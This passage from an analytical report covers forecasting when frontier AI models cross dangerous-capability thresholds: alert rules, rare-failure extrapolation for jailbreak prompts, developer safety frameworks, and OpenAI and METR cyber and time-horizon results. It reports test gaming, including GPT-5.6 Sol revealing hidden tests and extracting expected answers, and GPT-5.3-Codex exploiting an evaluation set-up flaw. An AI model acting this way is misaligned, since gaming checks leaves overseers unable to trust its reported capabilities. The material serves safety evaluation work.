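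These comparisons show that the estimated current gain from enhancements is shrinking for new models on one well-studied benchmark. They don't show how much an old model will gain from methods invented later, and they are weak evidence about tasks that developers neglect. Retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, so the gain can still be large in September 2026. Developers also have less commercial reason to train models for work such as weapons research than for coding, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the convergence on SWE-bench extends to such work without testing it.

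## Building leading indicators for risk thresholds

A forecast of a benchmark score is a useful warning only if someone knows which score would be dangerous. The score is evidence of a capability, which may or may not reach the developer's risk threshold. Whether a model past that threshold contributes to harm depends on who uses it and which safeguards are in place. A leading indicator has to connect the score to the capability, the threshold and the potential harm, early enough for the developer to strengthen its safeguards.

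### From a threshold in words to a test score

Developers mostly define risk thresholds in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, defines two of its thresholds without specifying a test or a score. One is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher.

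Quantitative thresholds are rare elsewhere too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies, and eight got 10% or less for defining thresholds quantitatively. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what counts as meaningful. OpenAI was a partial exception. One of its thresholds is an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months.

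To link a written risk threshold to a test score, a tester works out what a model at the threshold could do, finds tasks that need the same skills, and chooses a pass mark. Each step loses some of the threshold's meaning. A written test on laboratory problems leaves out buying materials, working by hand and recovering from a failed experiment. It also leaves out the person the model is supposed to help. The tester could set the pass mark by testing people who already have the ability, but a model might match their score through broad knowledge while lacking their practical judgment.

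Developers can more easily test for an ability that a model would need before it reached a threshold. For its research thresholds, Anthropic checked whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails these tasks almost certainly can't replace a researcher, but one that passes may still be far from able to. Under version 2.2, a pass meant that Anthropic should begin the full tests and have stronger security nearly ready.

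A checkpoint can give this warning only once. The best models in AISI's cybersecurity tests already complete most tasks of that length given enough tokens. If the same is true of software engineering, the checkpoint can no longer show how close a model is to the threshold.

Reaching a risk threshold is also an imprecise indicator of harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum capability a model would need to contribute to severe harm. Reaching that level makes the harm possible but doesn't guarantee it. The company added "tracked capability levels" because less severe but still significant risks may appear below the critical levels.

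### Measurements that change early

Rare successes are one possible early sign, because an actor may be able to exploit them through repeated attempts or make them more frequent through training. Pass@k at a large k therefore tends to rise before the single-attempt score does. But testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand success, so they can run this test only for a few critical tasks. They also have to read the successful answers to rule out lucky guesses.

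The slope of the inference curve indicates how much a model could gain without new methods. Two models can have the same score at the tester's budget, but if one has a much steeper curve, it will gain far more as prices fall. Testers can detect this difference only by measuring scores at more than one budget.

Snell and colleagues found that light fine-tuning can bring out a skill before a model shows it unaided. A large jump in the score after a little training is therefore a warning sign for both the present model and the next one.

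For long tasks, success rates on individual steps are more informative than the success rate on the whole task. AISI's simulated network takes 32 steps to capture. If an agent had one try at each step and succeeded 90% of the time, it would complete the whole attack in about 3% of runs. At 98% per step, it would complete the attack in about 52% of runs. A tester who counts only complete attacks would see almost none until shortly before they become common. Real agents can retry, and one step may be much harder than the rest, so the tester should track the success rate on the hardest step as well as the average across steps.

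The performance records that outsiders set with an unchanged model measure overhang directly, and they reflect ideas the developer never had. However, outsiders can only set these records after the model is released, and few people work on old models.

If open-weight models usually reach a given score some months after closed ones, that lag is roughly how long restrictions on a closed model can keep the capability out of general reach. The lag depends on the inference budget. Goemans and colleagues report that a new way of combining answers let Qwen3-4B, a small open model, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Measuring the lag at one fixed budget may therefore overestimate it.

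### When to raise an alert

These measurements help to estimate how much a score could rise before the next test. The developer then needs a rule for acting on the estimate:

raise an alert if P(S + G ≥ T) > α

S is the latest score, G is the gain from all sources before the next test, T is the score that corresponds to the threshold, and α is the highest acceptable chance of crossing the threshold between tests. G includes gains that are already possible but the tester didn't find.

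Suppose the model scores 40, the threshold is 70, and G follows a normal distribution with a mean of 15 points and a standard deviation of 10. The model crosses the threshold if it gains at least 30 points, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of this is about 7%.

With a mean gain of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the score at which the alert begins is:

alert line = T − μ − zσ

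For a limit of 5%, z is 1.645, so the alert line is 70 − 15 − 16.45, or about 39. A model that scores 40, just above the line, should set off an alert. The safety buffer, the distance from the alert line to the threshold, is 31 points. Slightly more than half of it covers uncertainty about the gain, and the rest covers the expected gain.

The right limit depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If crossing the threshold without safeguards would do 20 times as much damage as unnecessary safeguards, an alert is worthwhile once the chance of crossing exceeds 1 in 20. For a catastrophic risk, the ratio would be much higher, so the limit should be lower. A limit of 1% lowers the alert line to 32.

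A longer interval between tests also lowers the line, because capability can grow more before the next test. Suppose the mean of 15 and the standard deviation of 10 describe a six-month period. The mean grows in proportion to time. The standard deviation grows with the square root of time if surprises in different periods are independent, but in proportion to time if the main uncertainty is the underlying rate of progress, because an error in the rate then repeats in every period.

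| Period to cover | Mean gain | Alert line if surprises are independent | Alert line if the rate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.5 | 51 | 54 |
| 6 months | 15 | 39 | 39 |
| 9 months | 22.5 | 27 | 23 |
| 12 months | 30 | 17 | 7 |

The period has to include the time needed to prepare safeguards. A developer that tests every six months and needs three months to improve its security should use the nine-month line. With annual tests, the line is so low that almost any useful model would set off an alert. Testing more often is therefore an alternative to a large buffer, though each test requires money and staff time.

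The basic example leaves out several uncertainties. The next table adds them one at a time.

| Addition to the six-month example | Chance of crossing from a score of 40 | Alert line at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 39 |
| Sampling error from a test with only 100 tasks | 9% | 37 |
| Uncertainty about T, with a standard deviation of 8 points | 12% | 34 |
| A 5% chance of a sudden further gain of 25 points | 11% | 34 |

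A sudden gain of 25 points is realistic, since two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by that much. A normal distribution fitted to a period when scores changed little would give such a jump a probability near zero. For scores close to 0% or 100%, the calculation should also use log-odds instead of points.

Because the rule is simple, the quality of the warning depends almost entirely on μ, σ and T. Forecasters currently have little data on how much fixed models gain over time, and T comes from expert judgment. Writing the numbers down still lets other people see which assumption caused or prevented an alert, and dispute it.

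### Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

Some dangers depend on the number of requests a model receives. A test set may have a thousand prompts, while users send deployed models billions of requests a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict failures at deployment scale from smaller tests in which none had occurred. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the study used its models.

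Their starting point is the "elicitation probability" of a prompt, the chance that a single random answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses can still have a small probability of getting through. In a larger set of prompts, the worst one will usually have a higher elicitation probability, and the method predicts how fast this maximum grows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test set.
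2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel shape, for which the line in step 3 is approximately straight. If Q(n) is the predicted elicitation probability of the worst of n prompts, the line implies a power law:

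−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−1/|a|)

Here c is a constant equal to e^(b/a). As an illustration, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third with every tenfold increase in n, and extending the pattern gives:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
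| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

A tester who tries 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures, but should still expect at least one user among a million to find a prompt that causes a failure about once in 15 tries.

Many weak prompts can also add up to a serious risk. If a model gives one answer to each of n prompts, then:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

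If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, even though any single prompt will almost certainly fail.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write many prompts asking for instructions on 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, p was the chance that the model would produce one specified harmful sentence. Testers can calculate this in a single pass through the model, without sampling thousands of answers, so they can measure probabilities far below the 1 in 10,000 that limited Kazdan and colleagues' work with recorded attempts.

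The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. In a safety test, overestimating is usually less harmful than underestimating, but it causes more false alarms.

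Checking for one specified sentence can miss dangerous answers, because a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full answers per prompt and counted those that contained a key word. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. This measure is closer to what a developer would want to know, though a key word doesn't prove that the instructions work.

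The method also predicted some of the model's own behavior. The researchers generated system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding being shut down. For questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed the chance of the bad choice above 50%, the average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Answers to multiple-choice questions may be weak evidence of what an agent would do during real work.

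The method has several limits as an early warning. The largest extrapolation was three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand test prompts to a billion requests would take six. A line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts were in the test. The method also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers adapt to whatever the model refuses. A new scaffold or jailbreak would break this assumption, so the method forecasts only the gain from more attempts with known techniques.

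Jones and colleagues suggest also using the method after release. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability in current traffic and keep updating its forecast of how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. This would help with the problem of changing prompts, because the data would reflect current use.

### What developers and regulators do

Google DeepMind's approach is the closest to the alert rule. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Version 3.1 sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. These thresholds express the condition P(S + G ≥ T) in words, but the framework gives no figure for the expected gain or the acceptable chance. The company tries to test with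 suitable scaffolds and inference budgets, and may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer too small.

A company may adjust an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk is still acceptable and the model still seems far from the critical level. This is reasonable after a false alarm. Outsiders would trust the change more easily if the company had stated beforehand how large a gain it expected from enhancements after training.

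Google DeepMind fully assesses a model before its first external release. For later versions, it first checks whether capabilities have risen materially. This check isn't triggered when users build better scaffolds for an unchanged model, so the company has to detect those gains through its monitoring after release.

The framework makes a sensible exception for AI research. Other actors may put far more effort into getting a model to help with a cyberattack than the developer put into testing it, but Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. It can therefore judge how close a model is to the AI research threshold partly by how much the model speeds up the company's own research.

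Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original September 2023 version set capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. That version also included a quantitative safety buffer, which Stelling and colleagues note was missing from version 2.2.

Version 2.2 instead used two triggers for a new comprehensive assessment. The first was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in training methods. The second was six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic measured these gains in calendar time because it had no better metric for their effect, and a forecast of overhang would supply one.

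The yearly estimates in the second section give a rough check on whether six months was a suitable period. If enhancements are worth a factor of 3 in training compute each year, six months of them are worth a factor of 1.7. At Lifland and colleagues' preferred rate of 10 a year, six months are worth 3.2, and at their highest rate of 40 a year, 6.3. In most of this range, the six-month limit would have triggered a new assessment before enhancements were worth a fourfold increase in compute, and a shorter period would have been needed only at the highest estimates.

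A model could stay under the old safeguards only if it was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The assessment therefore had to include expected gains, but not surprising gains or gains that only a few well-equipped actors could obtain. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model met this standard, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold.

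OpenAI made a similar decision in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. A precautionary classification is useful when nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to a threshold, because the safeguards begin as soon as testers can no longer rule out that the model has reached it. The timing then depends on how much evidence the company requires to rule that out.

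Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, still defines thresholds in words. Its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons closely resembles the previous one. Version 3 also added Risk Reports, which explain how a model's capabilities, the likely threats and the safeguards fit together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't specify in detail and in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry therefore call for a strong argument from developers that their models are safe, rather than a fixed set of safety levels.

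This helps with overhang because an argument can cover a new scaffold that nobody foresaw when writing the policy. But outsiders can't calculate an alert line from such an argument beforehand or check later whether the company acted in time. Anthropic itself concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment.

In version 3.4, a model passes the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold also applies if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible main cause. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, and a doubled pace would multiply it by 81. Such a doubling is hard to confirm until it has been under way for some time. Anthropic can act on a doubling it expects or one it has observed. It also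 says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

These frameworks began as voluntary documents, but laws increasingly refer to them. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. Goemans and colleagues note that the Code also requires monitoring after release. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This may discourage companies from being precise, because a regulator can more easily show that a company ignored its alert line if the line is a published number.

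### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria, including how the company accounts for post-training enhancements. For full marks, a framework would have to either document how its tests include these enhancements or use forecasts based on past progress to justify the size of a safety margin for later ones. The margin should also reflect the kind of model, since reasoning models can gain more from extra inference.

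The table compares this criterion with two related ones. The elicitation column shows how well each company justified the claim that its tests match the effort a real attacker might make. The frequency column covers commitments to repeat tests regularly.

| Company | Later enhancements | Elicitation | Frequency of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 75% |
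| OpenAI | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Amazon | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Half the companies scored 0% on later enhancements, and none scored above 50%. Microsoft earned its score by committing to retest models at least every six months to check for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic earned its score for the provision in version 2.2 on widely accessible enhancements.

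OpenAI described its elicitation methods best but got no credit for a schedule for repeating its tests. Naver promised new tests every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, but didn't explain how those tests would match an attacker's effort. Either gap can hide overhang, because even a thorough test goes out of date if it isn't repeated, and weak tests keep missing the same abilities however often they are run.

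Most companies also paid little attention to changes outside their own models. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for monitoring such changes, which include better attackers and cheaper elicitation. Google DeepMind scored 50% and Meta 25%. Meta notes in its framework that money may become less of an obstacle to misuse over time, as one would expect from a forecast of inference gain.

The scores measure only companies' written frameworks, and a company may test more carefully than its framework requires. They also involve judgment, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, so their scores apply to the earlier versions.

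### Watching for new methods after release

Since a test before release can't include methods that don't exist yet, Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep assessing released models as new techniques appear. They suggest watching agent benchmark leaderboards, such as those for GAIA, SWE-bench and Cybench, as well as GitHub, arXiv, Reddit and X. Developers could also work with third parties that follow how people use the models, and share information with each other about attackers.

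A leaderboard entry shows a gain on only one public task with one model. To find out whether the method matters for a threshold, the developer has to run it with its own released models on its tests for dangerous capabilities. If the score rises, so does S in the alert rule. The size of the gain and the date the method became available also provide data for estimating μ and σ. The record should also include methods that didn't help.

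Monitoring works best where people have a reason to publish. Researchers and companies advertise better coding agents, and others copy them within weeks or months. But a criminal group or intelligence service with a better scaffold for breaking into networks has strong reasons to keep it secret. Public sources therefore show only the gains available to everyone, and may lag behind what the most capable private actors have found. They contain almost no information about asset gain, which depends on restricted data or equipment.

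Developers can see some of this private activity on their own services, but not when an attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines. Cloud companies might notice some cases on rented hardware. Goemans and colleagues describe a system that would inspect records only if a classifier found signs of dangerous content and the customer's use of inference compute also rose sharply, with exceptions for verified legitimate work. They acknowledge that privacy law, contracts and technical costs may make this impractical, and that heavy inference use may become too common to stand out.

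A developer can allow for private progress it can't observe by lengthening the period in the alert rule. If private actors might be three months ahead of the public record, a developer that tests every six months should plan for nine months of gains. In the example, this lowers the alert line from 39 to about 27 if surprises are independent. Nobody has measured that lead, so the three months, like the gains, would be an assumption.

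## Testing whether the indicators work

An alert rule combines an expected gain and a margin of error into a precise-looking number, but both inputs are mostly guesses. Researchers can test these guesses by comparing alerts with what happened afterwards. But the comparison can mislead if they choose the indicator in hindsight, because so many benchmark scores rose in 2025 and 2026 that it is easy to find one that rose before a dangerous capability appeared.

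### Fixing the rules in advance

A fair test could follow five steps:

1. Write down the indicator, the threshold and the last date for a crossing before seeing any results. "Cyber scores will rise" is too vague to test. A testable forecast names the tasks, the budget for each attempt and the score that counts as crossing. It also fixes how to treat refusals, cheating and broken tasks.
2. Use only information that the forecaster had on the forecast date. If someone measured a score in February and published it in May, an outsider's February forecast can't use it.
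3. Give every model a probability of crossing, including models that seem safe. A list of alerts alone can't show which crossings the forecaster missed.
4. Test on later methods and later models separately. To check a forecast of overhang, somebody has to rerun the same old model with newer scaffolds, budgets and training methods. To check a forecast for the next model, they test the next model.
5. Score the probabilities, and compare them with a simple alternative, such as assuming that last year's growth continues.

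In a backtest, the forecaster already knows roughly what happened and may choose a method that fits it. Registering forecasts of future events avoids this problem but takes longer. The earlier checks of Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts and of the curve for post-trained models followed parts of this protocol, but they tested predictions of benchmark scores, not warnings about thresholds.

Evaluators should record whether the capability appears, even if no harm follows. If a developer strengthens its safeguards after an alert and this prevents an attack, counting the alert as false would penalise the most useful warnings.

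### Measuring the warnings

Suppose developers release 20 models, and 4 of them cross a threshold within six months. The alert rule flags six models and is right about three:

| | Crossed | Did not cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No alert | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Three measures describe this result:

sensitivity = crossings with an alert / all crossings = 3/4 = 75%

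precision = correct alerts / all alerts = 3/6 = 50%

false-alarm rate = false alerts / models that did not cross = 3/16 = 19%

The sample is far too small to judge the rule. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 19% to 99%, so in the long run the rule might miss four out of five crossings or almost none. Six alerts placed at random among the 20 models would catch at least three of the four crossings about 6% of the time. Even if the rule had caught 30 of 40 crossings, the interval would run from 59% to 87%. These intervals also assume the models are independent, but models from the same company share data and methods.

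Whether 75% is good enough depends on how much damage each kind of error does. In the previous section's example, a missed crossing did 20 times as much damage as unnecessary safeguards. At that ratio, one miss and three false alarms do 23 units of damage, while safeguards on every model would do only 16. The developer would do better to always apply the safeguards than to follow this rule.

Lead time is the time between the alert and the crossing. An alert two weeks before a crossing counts as correct in the table, but it doesn't help much if the safeguards take three months to build. A tester should also calculate the sensitivity using only alerts that came early enough to act on. If one of the three correct alerts came too late, the sensitivity falls to 50%.

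Calibration means that events happen about as often as the forecaster said they would. Among models given a 20% chance of crossing a threshold, about one in five should cross it. This is hard to check with few cases, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten models a 20% chance each will see no crossings 11% of the time.

The Brier score measures calibration together with the ability to tell risky models from safe ones:

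Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the model crossed and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the example, a forecast of 20% for every model scores 0.16. A forecast of 50% for the six models with alerts and 7% for the rest scores 0.12. A real forecaster would usually do worse than that, because these probabilities match the results almost exactly.

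### What can stand in for real crossings

Companies have announced only a few threshold crossings. Rather than wait for 40, testers can try the indicators on other events in which capability gains arise in a similar way.

The closest substitutes for dangerous capabilities are harmless ones with the same structure. For a threshold on attacking networks, a tester could use repairing a faulty network, which also takes many dependent steps and gives quick feedback from the machines. For a chemical weapons threshold, planning how to produce a harmless compound would be a better match, since feedback from a laboratory comes slowly. However, developers train models heavily for useful work such as coding, so the harmless capability may arrive earlier and more smoothly than the dangerous one, and this difference is hard to remove.

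Difficult benchmarks provide many more threshold crossings, because a tester can record when models first reach 25%, 50% and 75% on each. But a model that reaches 75% has also passed the lower thresholds, so three thresholds on one benchmark are much less informative than one threshold on each of three unrelated benchmarks.

Older models are best for testing forecasts of overhang itself. The yearly reruns of old open-weight models proposed earlier would also show when each model passes a chosen score. Open-weight models repeat the progress of closed ones, so an indicator that gave warning before a closed model passed the score can be tested again on the open-weight models that follow. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in cyber capability, and that the gap has since narrowed.

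### The cyber thresholds of 2026

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are a useful real-world case because the company's models crossed two of them within seven months, and it published scores along the way. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or if, given a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

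OpenAI used three tests as preconditions for High. Capture-the-flag challenges test technical skill, and CVE-Bench tests how consistently a model exploits flaws in web applications. The Cyber Range tests whole attacks on simulated networks, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. These are the scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025):

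| Model and date | Capture-the-flag | CVE-Bench | Cyber Range | Treated as High? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 27% | – | – | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 76% | – | 60% | No |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | Same as the next model | 87% | 53% | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | No material change | 90% | 80% | Yes |

The capture-the-flag score gave the earliest warning. It nearly tripled between August and November, which would have triggered any sensible alert rule. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) that it expected models to become High "in the near future". GPT-5.3-Codex followed 79 days later, on 5 February. The warning was correct, but it had no end date, so it could never have counted as a false alarm.

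The same score could not have been used to predict when the crossing would happen, because it barely changed between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. The CVE-Bench score rose by only 3 points, or about three more successes in roughly 100 runs. The large change was on the Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex had done slightly worse than its predecessor on that test, so someone extrapolating the trend in December would have predicted no crossing.

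Even that comparison uses information that wasn't available in November. The 60% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes from the February version of the test, which added several scenarios. A backtest dated November has to use the November version, in which the model passed six of the eight scenarios with published results.

Outside tests gave different results. In November, the security company Irregular found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had similar or slightly weaker attack capabilities than GPT-5. Irregular had not been able to experiment much with compaction, which OpenAI credited with much of the improvement in its own tests. By February, Irregular was using compaction, but its *Model Evaluation* described GPT-5.3-Codex as materially similar to the GPT-5.2 models. According to OpenAI's system card, the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage operations.

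OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February only as a precaution, so it is unclear whether the model crossed a capability threshold then. A forecaster can score "OpenAI will treat a model as High by 1 May", but that is a forecast of OpenAI's decision, and the capability may have arrived earlier or later.

### A trend that changed twice

Over the same period, AISI tracked its time horizon for cyber tasks at 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. Three doublings, for instance from 16 minutes to about two hours, would take 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second.

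Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had recalculated its February estimate leaving out each model in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check didn't test how well the trend would predict new models, so a forecaster who took that range as the full uncertainty would have been overconfident.

The February figure was also internal until AISI published it in May, along with the news that the two models had exceeded the trend. About three months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra. AISI's results may be the best early public sign of that step, but the suite was already too easy for both models, so it could not show how far they were from Critical.

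OpenAI's own notice was much shorter. Its evaluations of Astra had taken place over the previous few days, and it reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. On 1 September, 25 days later, it designated the model Critical. The table gives the lead time of each public warning:

| Public warning | Event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI expects High soon, 18 November 2025 | High, 5 February 2026 | 79 days |
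| OpenAI reports the rise to 76% and prepares for High, 10 December 2025 | High, 5 February 2026 | 57 days |
| AISI reports two models above trend, May 2026 | Critical not ruled out, 7 August 2026 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical, 7 August 2026 | Critical, 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

The last warning came weeks before Astra's release. OpenAI used that time to strengthen its protections, and it restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. The warning came late for risks during development, because Astra was already running inside the company. OpenAI had to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

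Only 208 days separated the first High from the first Critical. A developer that tests every six months and then needs three more months to prepare safeguards could have gone from one threshold to the next with only one test in between.

Two crossings at one company are too few to establish the indicators' sensitivity or false-alarm rate, especially since the warnings in the table were chosen because a crossing followed. Both crossings also involved new models, so they mostly test warnings about progress in general rather than about overhang. GPT-5.2-Codex would be a good model for testing overhang. According to OpenAI, it fell short in December only on consistency, so rerunning it with later scaffolds and larger budgets would show whether enhancements alone could have taken it past the threshold.

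### One model, three time horizons

In November 2025, METR made a forecast that, unlike most warnings, included a number and a date. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might soon be able to speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on their own outside human control. It measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks. To project how this would grow, it resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, and allowed for OpenAI having similar models internally before release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes.

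METR considered even 20 hours too little for the dangers in question, so it raised no alarm. The forecast assumed no breakthrough or unusually large increase in training compute.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours and says this is twice the figure for GPT-5.2. That puts GPT-5.2 at about 6 hours, well below the forecast limit. But the two are hard to compare, because METR (2026) had meanwhile changed its set of tasks. The change raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Raising the forecast limit by 55% as well would put it at about 21 hours.

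The old suite might not have revealed a breach anyway. METR estimated that the suite could measure horizons of at least about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours after removing seven faulty tasks, but considered both estimates too high. The new suite solved this problem only briefly. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and in February METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated.

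In June 2026, cheating made the outcome even harder to establish. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it tested in its ReAct scaffold. In some tasks, the model slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways. The last column applies a hypothetical threshold of 20 hours.

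| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Past 20 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | Yes |

Whether a forecast is right therefore depends on the scoring rule, even for the same model and the same runs. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. The choice of rule mattered much less in November, when counting cheating as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

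Each of the three rules for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model may also be able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR didn't regard any of the figures as robust. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is reasonable for a safety decision, but it can't validate a forecast based on the same trend, because the judgment partly assumes that the trend holds. Validating the forecast would require closing the loopholes, rerunning the affected tasks and reporting the rate of cheating separately.

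In cybersecurity, finding a loophole can be evidence of capability. In a Cyber Range scenario about evading detection, GPT-5.3-Codex first succeeded by using a flaw that OpenAI had overlooked in its set-up. The model failed after OpenAI fixed the flaw. OpenAI counted the scenario as a failure in its published results, although it described the model's approach as realistic. A protocol should specify in advance whether such a success counts.

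### When safeguards and leaked answers change the score

Safeguards can hide a rise in capability. On questions about practical biology knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking appeared to do worse than other models because it refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so for 0.1%. When OpenAI decides whether a model has passed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes. This makes it less likely to miss a dangerous model, but it can also make a model appear to pass a threshold when it hasn't. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every question in another biology test, so it would score 100% under this rule without showing any knowledge.

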